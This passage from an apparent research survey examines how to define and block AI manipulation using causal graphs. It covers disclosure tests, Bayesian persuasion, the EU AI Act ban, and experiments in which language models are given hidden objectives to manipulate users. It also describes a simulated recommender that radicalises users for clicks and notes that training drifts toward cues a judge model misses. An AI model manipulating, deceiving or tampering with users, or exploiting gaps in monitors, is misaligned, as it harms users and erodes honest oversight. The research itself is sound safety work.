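One way to make hiddenness precise is to ask whether the recipient would respond in the same way if told about the influence. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggested something similar in 2005, when he described manipulation as working through a chain of events that succeeds only because the person is unaware of it. Let $K$ be 1 if the recipient knows how and why the system chose its action $d$, and 0 if not. With $H$ as the recipient's response, the influence passes the test if

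$$H_{d,\,K=1} = H_{d,\,K=0}.$$

Ms Jackson's doctor fails the test. If he had explained that he quoted the death rate because it makes patients refuse, she would presumably have insisted on the treatment. The usual counterexamples to the bypassing view pass the test. Smokers can see that a photograph is meant to frighten them, and it may work just as well. A listener who learns that they believed a doctor because doctors are usually reliable has no reason to stop believing the doctor. The test also partly answers the reader's objection, because it gives a definite result for each person once we have decided what to tell them.

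The test differs from Susser and colleagues' definition in one respect. If customers have not noticed why the salad is at eye level, but would still take it if a sign explained the arrangement, the influence is covert by that definition but passes the test. I think the test is more useful here because the customers' ignorance did not affect their choice.

This definition doesn't identify an arrow to block, because the same arrow can carry covert or open influence depending on whether the user knows how the system works ($K$). A designer can leave every arrow in place and score the system by how informed users respond, so that the objective is to maximise expected utility under $do(K=1)$. An experiment can estimate this score by telling a random group of users how the system works and recording what they do. The designer doesn't have to combine two incompatible worlds, as many path-specific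 objectives require, or make up an ideal user's responses.

The score depends on what the designers tell the users. Klenk asks whether what must be hidden is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was produced. On the last reading, any unlabeled AI-written text would count as manipulative. On the other two, designers still have a lot of freedom in how they word the disclosure. "We chose this because viewers like you enjoy it" and "we chose this because viewers like you can't stop" may both be true of the same video, but far fewer people might watch it after reading the second.

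Disclosure can also have no effect. In the recommender model, the user watches addictive content regardless of what they know, so the addictive policy passes the test and scores as high as before. If 40 per cent of informed users would instead switch the content off, and a view is again worth 2, the addictive policy averages 1.2 per informed user and still beats the helpful policy. It does worse than the helpful policy only if most informed users would stop watching.

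### Manipulation in plain sight

An addicted user who knows what the app is doing is one of many apparent cases of open manipulation. Klenk mentions an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home. Buyers may recognise the trick and still fall for it. He also discusses the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Its victims usually know what the company is doing to them. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are just as obvious.

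Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. This may be true of some guilt trips, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Other philosophers have proposed that manipulation requires hiding only the manipulator's real intentions. Noggle objects that the teenager's intentions are plain too.

A defender could accept this and say that open pressure isn't manipulation. Someone who keeps a subscription because cancelling takes an hour has arguably made a reasonable choice between bad options. On this view, imposing the hour is still wrong, but a designer needs another rule to prevent it. This is one reason some researchers, including Kenton and colleagues in their work on language agents, count an influence as manipulation if it meets any of several conditions.

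Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it makes it disappear, which encourages regulators to train victims to spot it instead of restraining those responsible. This objection is fair against warning labels but weaker against training a system on informed users' responses, because the system then gains nothing from users' ignorance, whether or not they read a label. Such a system could still learn to build roach motels, since informed customers get stuck in them too.

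Researchers also disagree about the damage hidden influence does. Susser and colleagues hold that it threatens people's autonomy, apart from any economic harm. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If they are right, a system's result on the disclosure test doesn't show whether the system reduces its users' autonomy.

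### A rational judge who knows everything

Untempted users and informed users both improve on real ones, so it is natural to consider a user who is both. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far an influencer can steer a perfectly rational recipient who knows exactly what the influencer is doing.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. (They assume that she convicts when she is indifferent.) Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

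With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. The probability of an incriminating result is then

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

and the probability of guilt given that result is $0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5$. This is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

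| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Innocent and convicted | Judge decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The prosecutor cannot win a conviction more than 60 per cent of the time. A rational judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all the possible results of the investigation, must equal the 0.3 she started with. If she needs a belief of at least 0.5 to convict, she can reach it at most 0.3/0.5 of the time. The last column shows that she gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right exactly as often as she would have been without it.

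On the bypassing view, the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge, because he gives her real evidence and she weighs it perfectly. She is already untempted, so replacing her with an untempted judge changes nothing. On the hidden-influence view, he does not manipulate her either, because she knows that he designed the investigation to secure as many convictions as possible.

Disclosure partly restrains the prosecutor. If the judge wrongly believed that every investigation was fully revealing, he could choose one that always points to guilt, and she would convict everyone. If we instead score him by how an informed judge would respond, that investigation is worthless to him because its result gives her no information. His best choice is then the investigation in the table. Informing her about the investigation's design lowers the conviction rate from 100 per cent to 60, but not to the 30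 per cent she would convict if she knew the truth.

The car dealer's assistant could do the same. Suppose only 30 per cent of the cars are sound, and the assistant must report inspections honestly but can choose how strict they are. A strict inspection that passes only sound cars sells 30 per cent of the cars. A lenient one that passes every sound car and three in seven faulty ones sells 60 per cent, and half the buyers get a faulty car. If buyers gain 1 from a sound car and lose 1 from a faulty one, they break even on average, so even customers who know how lenient the inspection is have no reason to refuse. An assistant trained on the responses of perfectly rational, fully informed customers would therefore learn to run lenient inspections.

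Blocking the path from the inspection result to the sale would remove this incentive, but also any reason to run an informative inspection. We might also decide that the prosecutor has done nothing wrong, since lawyers are supposed to choose evidence that helps their side. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the influencer as intending to manipulate the other person's action, though not as a moral criticism. Many people would object more strongly to an adviser that did the same while claiming to act for its customers.

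### Indifference to reasons

By Klenk's own definition, the prosecutor does manipulate. In *(Online) manipulation* (2022), he argued that manipulation is careless influence and can be open. In a later paper, he argues more precisely that manipulators choose their method because it works, and not in order to reveal reasons to the other person. They may still use good reasons when these happen to be effective, as in Gorin's examples. The definition can also apply to a system without intentions, if we ask what function its method serves.

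To detect indifference, Klenk tentatively suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A prosecutor with that aim would have run the fully revealing investigation, and an assistant with that aim would have run the strict inspection. Each did something else, although neither the judge nor the customer was irrational or uninformed.

The test compares policies, so, like the definition of deception, it could more easily support a training penalty than a choice of which edges to block. It also needs a model of what revealing reasons would involve, which Klenk says is still unspecified. The test can miss the indifference it is meant to detect. The helpful recommender shows users what they like, and a system designed to inform their choice might do the same, so the comparison finds no discrepancy. But the recommender's objective counts only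 whether they watch. If the addictive policy is manipulative because the system is indifferent to why people watch, then the helpful policy, which the same training could have produced, is manipulative too. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk, that generative AI systems might be manipulative by definition.

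## Definitions that combine several conditions

Many people would call a subscription that takes an hour to cancel manipulative, but definitions based on false belief or hidden influence miss it because it deceives nobody and hides nothing. One remedy is to list several faults and count an influence as manipulation if it has any of them. Another is to require several conditions together, which excludes health warnings and maths lessons.

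### A benefit and any one of three faults

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, chose the first remedy for systems that act only by producing text. They begin with tactics such as charm, guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. No single philosophical account covers all of these. If manipulation is trickery, charm and peer pressure fall outside it, and if it is pressure, many tricks do. Under their definition, a language agent manipulates a person when its message leads the person to respond in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of these reasons:

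- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a mistaken belief or a misplaced emotion.
- The person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost on them if they don't do what it says.

Kenton and colleagues leave out intention but require a benefit, to separate manipulation from error. For an AI system, they say, we can often identify the benefit from its objective function. Under their definition, a chatbot that accidentally frightens a user, with no effect on its reward, has made an error rather than manipulated the user.

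They admit that the definition may be too broad. It covers photographs of diseased lungs, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that work by making the listener briefly believe something false. They suggest that an agent that makes clear it is providing entertainment might be exempt. Otherwise they accept the extra cases because they would rather know about them for security reasons.

This is a good reason to use a broad definition for monitoring, where a person can review a flagged joke and dismiss it, but blocking allows no such review. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three tests wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless messages, independently of the others. Together they flag $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27 per cent. A reviewer might tolerate that many false alarms, but a designer who blocked every flagged route would remove much of the system's incentive to be useful.

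If the benefit that the definition requires is reward in training, a path-specific objective can also take an influence outside the definition without changing its effect on the reader. Suppose a recommender trained to ignore changes in opinion still radicalises a reader, who then clicks on more articles. The path-specific objective does not reward the extra clicks, so the radicalisation does not benefit the agent and does not count as manipulation, even though the company still earns money from those clicks.

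### Four conditions and the trouble with each

In their survey, Carroll and colleagues describe four conditions that a definition of manipulation might include: the system has an incentive to influence the person, it intends to do so, the influence is covert, and the influence is harmful. They do not settle on a definition, and including or omitting any of the conditions causes problems.

| Condition | If a definition requires it | If a definition leaves it out |
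|---|---|---|
| Incentive | It misses a system that manipulates by chance | It overlooks the cause that designers can most easily change |
| Intent | Somebody has to measure intent, and researchers disagree on how | Accidents count as manipulation |
| Covertness | Somebody has to decide what the person must be unaware of | Open persuasion and coercion may count too |
| Harm | Somebody has to decide which influence is harmful | Much useful influence counts |

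A definition that omits intent can count influence that seems accidental as manipulation. For example, a system that is still trying out actions at random during training might happen to influence someone covertly and harmfully, in a way that its objective rewards. It would meet the other three conditions, but it would seem to have done so by accident. Financial regulators disagree about whether to require intent. Market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

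Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The subscription that takes an hour to cancel does not fit this division well. Its victims know what is happening and object to it, but one definition of coercion that the survey cites requires that the victim be left only one acceptable option. Subscribers have two, because both paying and spending an hour to cancel are bearable.

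Designers write the objective themselves, but Carroll and colleagues point out that incentives also depend on the rest of the training set-up. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a program that has to predict two random numbers. Each is 0 on average, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict next time. Ordinary training reduces only the current error, and programs trained this way predicted 0 as intended. When the researchers added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst programs with copies of the best, programs often predicted more than 0.5, which made the later task easier, although the measure of success had not changed. A designer who drew the causal graph from the stated objective alone would have missed this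 path.

### What "any" and "all" do to the blocked edges

To turn a combined definition into a path-selection rule, we can block an edge whenever some policy could use it in a way that meets the definition. Let $E_i$ be the set of edges that some policy could use in a way that meets condition $i$. If any one condition is enough, the rule blocks every edge on any of the lists:

$$E_{\text{any}} = E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_n .$$

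Each extra alternative can only add edges. If the definition requires all the conditions, each extra requirement can only remove them, and

$$E_{\text{all}} \subseteq E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_n .$$

Suppose a streaming service trains an assistant to keep subscribers from leaving. The assistant can influence their decision through what it says about prices, which can create false beliefs; through a tearful farewell message, which can bypass deliberation; and through the number of steps it makes them complete, which can make cancelling harder. A rule that blocks only routes with all three faults would leave every route open. If one fault is enough, the rule blocks all three routes, and the assistant has no incentive to mention a discount that the subscriber would be glad to hear about.

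The second formula uses "is contained in" rather than "equals" because an edge can be on every list without any single act meeting every condition. Suppose the assistant has only two ways of influencing a subscriber's choice of plan. It can covertly steer them to a cheaper plan that suits them, or openly pester them into an expensive one that doesn't. A definition that requires both covertness and harm applies to neither act, because the first is harmless and the second is open. But the edge from the assistant's messages to the choice is on both the covertness list and the harm list, so a designer who drew up the lists separately and blocked every edge they shared would block this one for no reason. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the whole definition to particular acts first, and then look for the edges used by the acts that meet it.

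Adding conditions doesn't solve the problem in the car dealer example. A definition that requires all four of Carroll and colleagues' conditions may separate the assistant's lies from its true reports, but both exert influence through the same edge in the causal graph, so an objective that blocks that edge blocks both.

### Treating all intentional influence as suspect

Carroll and colleagues also describe a stricter position, which counts all intentional influence on users as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. They attribute this position to Krueger's team and to Kasirzadeh and Evans's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021).

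Kasirzadeh and Evans come close to stating a path-selection rule. In their causal graph, a recommendation affects both the system's record of recent clicks, which determines its reward, and the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks. They regard paths to reward that run only through the record as intended and safe, and paths that run through the user's opinions as undesirable. They call the use of an undesirable path "user tampering". A designer can apply this distinction before training and without ranking anyone's opinions.

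They also define a trained system as having actually exploited user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

They illustrate the behaviour they have in mind with a simulated recommender, which offers each user a series of 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The simulation assumes, based on some studies of social media, that users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The trained recommender first identified which side such a user was on. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the series, although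 they rarely clicked on these, and afterwards got more clicks on left-wing articles because their views had hardened. It tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows why this brings more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at the initial click rate would bring 12 clicks on average. The simulation caps the chance of a click at 75 per cent. If eight right-wing articles (an invented number) were enough to reach that cap, they would bring 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22 articles would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

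Every article in such a series could be accurate, and the users might be content with their new views. A definition based on false belief would not cover the strategy, and one based on harm would require an explanation of what is wrong with stronger political opinions. The strict rule covers the strategy without requiring false belief or harm. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue for managing incentives because designers can then discourage a whole class of strategies without predicting each one. They add that human feedback may not solve the problem, because a system could get better feedback by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

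However, Krueger and colleagues hold a weaker view than the survey attributes to them. They write that shifts an algorithm causes in its own users are "not inherently bad or good", and they distinguish removing an incentive to change people from forbidding the change. They don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. They object to systems that improve their results by changing people when the designers did not want the systems to do so.

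The drawback of the strict position is clearest where influence is the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision, which is useful only because it gets them to brake. They say such influence is desirable because it serves the goal of fewer crashes. That justification requires somebody to state the goal, which is much easier for a collision alarm than for a news feed.

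Kasirzadeh and Evans also acknowledge that if a frozen model of the user's preferences determined the reward, a user who became interested in politics independently of the system would still get hardly any political articles. Avoiding this requires separating natural changes in preferences from those the system caused, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

Their rule is not strict enough in one respect, because it blocks only influence that changes preferences. Addictive content does not change preferences in the recommender with two ways to succeed, so the rule leaves its path open. Extending the rule to all intentional influence on behaviour would block that path, but good recommendations depend on the same path.

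### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Legislators have had to combine conditions too. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

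1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

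There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm.

The ban requires all four conditions, but most of them can be met in more than one way. Of the conditions in Carroll and colleagues' survey, it requires only harm. Intent is optional because an effect is enough. The guidelines cite the survey when they explain that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it to. They exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Covertness is optional too, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The Article does not mention the system's incentives.

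Two of the Commission's examples show how much the ban depends on harm. In the first, a well-being chatbot urges users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The ban covers this chatbot even if its provider meant well. In the second, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the ban does not cover it because significant harm is unlikely. Kenton and colleagues' definition would count the second chatbot as manipulative if its training rewarded it when users quit smoking.

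The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. By then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but withdrew nothing already in force.

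There appears to be no public decision under Article 5(1)(a) so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In January 2026, Carette wrote in *Boundaries Of AI* that the guidelines still needed formal approval.

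### Could the ban choose paths?

The ban describes a causal chain from a technique to a distorted decision and then to harm. A designer could draw this chain, add an arrow from the decision to the system's reward, and block the arrow from the technique to the decision, but whether this works depends on the technique.

Blocking an influence path works best for subliminal techniques. A picture that flashes too briefly for anyone to notice can have its own node in the graph, and blocking the edge from that node to the viewer's choice usually loses nothing of value. (The guidelines do allow subliminal methods in a language course whose students have freely agreed to them.) Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, which reaches people along the same edge as accurate information, so blocking that edge would block both.

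Purposefully manipulative techniques are harder to place in a causal graph because the Act does not define them. The guidelines describe them as techniques designed or objectively aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, so the modeller must decide which influences undermine autonomy. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) offers definitions and identifies three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from research in psychology and behavioural economics. A modeller could give each listed technique its own node if the technique can be separated from the rest of the message.

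The requirement of significant harm makes the ban a poor rule for choosing which edges to block, even where the technique is easy to isolate. The same flashed picture could fall under the ban if it were used to sell ruinous loans but not if it were used to sell chewing gum. A designer who followed the Article exactly would have to predict the harm and would leave the edge open for chewing gum. The Commission argues for a narrow reading because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. Blocking an edge doesn't punish anyone, so this argument gives no reason to leave the edge open for chewing gum.

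A path-specific objective does not guarantee that a system complies with the ban either, because the Article also covers distortion that occurs as a side effect. The authorities would decide whether the objective counts as one of the precautions that excuse incidental manipulation, and they would presumably also ask what the provider had done about foreseeable side effects.

Two newer bans in the same Article depend more directly on a system's design. Since 2 December 2026, they have prohibited systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can breach them without intending such output if the system's design makes it foreseeable and reproducible without significant modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

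A similar test for manipulation would suit designers better than Article 5(1)(a), because they could apply it before anyone was harmed. But they would first have to recognise manipulative output. An inspector can identify a forbidden image from what it shows and whether the person in it consented, whereas whether a sentence manipulates its reader can depend on what the reader already believes and wants, and on why the system selected it.

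## Dividing a mixed channel and measuring its parts

When one arrow carries both welcome and unwelcome influence, the main remedy is to split the message into several variables and block the arrows from only some of them. Whether this helps depends on how the parts combine in the reader's response and whether anyone can measure them.

### Accuracy and emotional force

Suppose an app sends people news about health and earns a reward when they share it. Each message has an accuracy $a$ and an emotional force $e$, both between 0 and 1, and the designer wants to reward only accuracy. A path-specific objective does this by using a default value $\bar e$ in place of each message's real emotional force. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

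If the chance of sharing is $0.5a + 0.3e$, the objective becomes $0.5a + 0.3\bar e$. The second term is now the same for every message, so the app gains nothing by frightening people. A fully accurate message still scores 0.5 more than a fully inaccurate one, whatever default $\bar e$ the designer chooses.

Now suppose the chance of sharing is $a \times e$, because people ignore both dull facts and unfounded alarm. The objective becomes $a\bar e$, so the value of accuracy depends entirely on the default $\bar e$.

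| Default emotional force | Gain from full accuracy if the response is $0.5a + 0.3e$ | Gain from full accuracy if the response is $a \times e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Setting the default to 0, to represent a message with no emotional force, gives every message a score of 0 when the two parts are multiplied, so the app is no longer rewarded for accuracy either. A default of 0.2 still rewards accuracy, but not enough to make checking the facts worthwhile if checking lowers the app's score by 0.3 per message. When the parts are added, checking is worthwhile under any default.

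The choice of default can reverse the incentive. If calm people prefer to share accurate messages and frightened people prefer rumours, the chance of sharing might be $0.5 + a(0.5 - e)$. Full accuracy then raises the score by 0.5 if $e$ is set to 0 by default, but lowers it by 0.5 if $e$ is set to 1.

Division therefore works best when the response is a sum $g(a) + h(e)$, in which accuracy contributes the same amount at every level of emotion. If accuracy always helps but helps more at some levels, the default determines how much the app gains from it. If accuracy helps at some levels and hurts at others, the default determines whether the app has a reason to inform people or mislead them. A designer can check for this problem by calculating the scores with several defaults and seeing whether the best message changes.

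Farquhar and colleagues prefer to take defaults from a trusted policy, which here might mean using the tone a good health editor would use. This avoids the problem with a default of zero, but the designer then has to decide how emotional health news should be.

### Parts that overlap

Accuracy and emotional force are also hard to keep apart, because accurate health warnings can be frightening in themselves. A further division can help. Let $s$ be the alarm that wording and pictures add, and suppose that $e = 0.5a + s$, while the chance of sharing is again $0.5a + 0.3e$. If the designer blocks the arrow from $s$ to $e$ and leaves the arrow from $e$ to sharing open, the objective is

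$$0.5a + 0.3(0.5a + \bar s) = 0.65a + 0.3\bar s.$$

The app now gets credit for the fear that the facts alone cause, but not for the fear that its presentation adds. A defender of graphic health warnings would want roughly this, but someone still has to decide whether a photograph of diseased lungs is part of the facts or the presentation.

Dividing the message does not separate lies from honest reports. If a modeller gives the car dealer's assistant an extra variable for whether its message is true, no arrow runs from that variable to the sale, so there is no path to block. A customer who hears that a car is sound reacts the same way whether or not it is. The health app gains from accuracy only because its readers can partly recognise it. If they couldn't, the 0.5 in the formula would be 0, and if the app also gained nothing from emotion, every message would serve it equally well. Splitting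 a recommender's content into its match with the user's taste and its addictiveness avoided this difficulty, because an untempted user responds only to the match.

### Who draws the nodes

Statisticians developed the theory of such divisions for medical treatments. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces it to a 2010 paper by Robins and Richardson, who split a treatment into meaningful components that act through different pathways. Their standard example is a cigarette, which contains nicotine and other toxins.

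*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses the example to predict the effect of a product that nobody has yet smoked. Smokers take in nicotine and the other toxins together, and non-smokers take in neither. We want to know how many smokers would have heart attacks if they switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure, and that nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. People who switched would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers, but at each level of blood pressure they would have the heart attack risk of smokers:

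$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{n=0,\,o=1}] = \sum_m \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=1, M=m]\,P(M=m \mid A=0).$$

Here $A$ is smoking, $M$ is high blood pressure and $Y$ is a heart attack. The variables $n$ and $o$ indicate whether a person takes in nicotine and the other toxins, respectively. Suppose that 40 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and that a smoker's risk of a heart attack is 10 per cent with high blood pressure and 5 per cent without it. Ordinary smokers then have an average risk of 7 per cent. The formula predicts a risk of $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$ per cent for smokers who switch to the new cigarettes. Once these are on sale, an experiment can test the prediction.

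Data on ordinary smokers and non-smokers can support such a prediction only if no variable responds directly to both components, which is much like the condition that rules out a recanting witness. This condition often fails for messages. Readers probably trust a message partly for its accuracy and partly for its tone, so if accurate messages have always been calm, we can't learn from past records how people would react to an accurate, emotional one. But a message designer can create the missing combinations more easily than the cigarette researcher can. The designer can send accurate and inaccurate messages, each in a calm and an emotional version, to randomly chosen readers and observe their responses directly.

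The experiment is informative only if the two variables are real parts of the message. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) explains that blocking separate edges has a natural meaning when someone could, in principle, change the components separately. For example, a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) adds that the components given together must have the same effect as the original treatment. A designer can check this for text by rewriting a message while keeping its accuracy and emotional force the same. If people respond differently to the new version, the two variables omit something, such as humour or an air of authority.

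In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, the components are "proposed by the investigator", who has to know what it would mean to change one without changing the other. No statistical procedure supplies them. The paper warns that one can always make two copies of the treatment variable and give them different names. These copies fit the statistical pattern of the divided graph perfectly but provide no information about cause and effect. A company could similarly draw separate nodes for "information" and "engagement" without knowing how to change one but not the other.

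### Concepts the system may not share

Even a sensible division uses human concepts, and the trained system may not use the same ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may not distinguish between a person's beliefs and their preferences, or may divide the world in very different ways. Its plans might then not look like plans to change anyone's mind, even if they have that effect. They add that translating reliably between the system's concepts and ours could be computationally infeasible or impossible.

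They also mention encouraging evidence. Researchers found patterns of neural activity that corresponded to the status of the flag in a system trained to play capture the flag. Others found that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to represent the board. But the rules of these games define the flag and the board exactly, whereas people disagree about where informing someone ends and alarming them begins.

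The designer can still calculate a path-specific objective when there is a mismatch, because the calculation uses the designer's variables. But the system may find a way of influencing people that those variables do not capture. Suppose the measure of emotional force detects frightening words but not the order in which a message presents its facts. If the app can frighten people by putting the worst case first, the objective counts the extra shares as the result of something other than emotion and rewards them, so training encourages the app to use that order.

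### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the means of influence and its effects separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one condition, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

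To measure changes in belief, the researchers asked participants to rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Participants who started neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. To measure behaviour, the researchers invited participants to take actions that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or donating part of their bonus payment.

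To measure the means, the researchers had another language model search the replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They searched only the conversations about public policy, where they had validated this model as a judge. The percentages below for belief and behaviour are calculated from their published counts.

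| Conversations about public policy | Told to use manipulative tactics | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

When told to manipulate people, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often, but none of the outcomes changed significantly. With or without that instruction, the model changed views and won signatures more often than the cards did. The frequency of these cues was therefore a poor guide to how much the model influenced people.

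The result does not show that manipulative cues are ineffective, because the instructions may have changed other things too. In the additive example, a message with accuracy 0.8 and emotional force 0.1 gets the same response, 0.43, as one with accuracy 0.62 and emotional force 0.4. If manipulation replaces good arguments instead of adding to them, comparing total responses will hide its effect. Only one version of the model received the instruction not to deceive, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

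The manipulative instructions did make a difference in some of the other conversations. Among people who already favoured the investment the model was promoting, or had no preference, 49 per cent strengthened their view when the model had these instructions, compared with 42 per cent when it had only the goal. In the health conversations, 55 per cent of those who had preferred the other supplement switched when the model had the instructions, compared with 41 per cent when it didn't. Nobody counted the cues in these conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues account for the differences.

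Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was promoting if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. A single node for emotional force would mix these opposite associations. But the associations may not be causal. A model might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, in which case such appeals would be associated with failure even if each one made success slightly more likely. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

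The cues are hard to recognise. The judge was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate, measured against human labels, on a set of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed some of the difficult cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and agreed even less with the lay labellers. A path-specific objective requires a value for the blocked variable in every message, including the difficult ones, and training would push the system towards whatever the judge misses.

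Simulated users may not solve the problem. In artificial conversations, 64.5 per cent of replies contained a cue with the manipulative instructions and 22.3 per cent with only the goal, more than double the rates with real people. The artificial conversations also differed in other ways, because the researchers had assigned the simulated participants various levels of expertise and resistance. Among real people, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an estimate of how people respond to a message in one country may be wrong in another.

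Much of a model's influence may come through information. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that the factual richness of a model's replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. A 2025 study by Lin and colleagues found that models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. If this holds more widely, a designer could block emotional cues and lose little useful persuasion. But it also suggests that blocking them would do little to stop a system from misleading people by choosing which facts to present.

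### The same tactics with warned users

Another way to separate means from effects is to keep the manipulative agent the same and change what users know about it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. The model might, for example, steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants saw a warning in the chat window after the model's third reply. From then on, the window labelled manipulative replies and let users look up the tactic and hidden aim behind each one.

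Users moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's objective on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. This is a partial, real-world version of the disclosure test, which measures whether influence still works on people who know about it. About four fifths of the effect depended on users not having the warnings. A system scored on informed users' responses would therefore have gained much less from these tactics.

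The warnings probably did more than cancel the manipulative part of each message. Users who saw them also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and the agent as less capable. Because the agent always had a harmful objective, the experiment can't show whether warned users would have rejected good advice too. If they would, scoring a system on their responses would weaken its incentive to give good advice.

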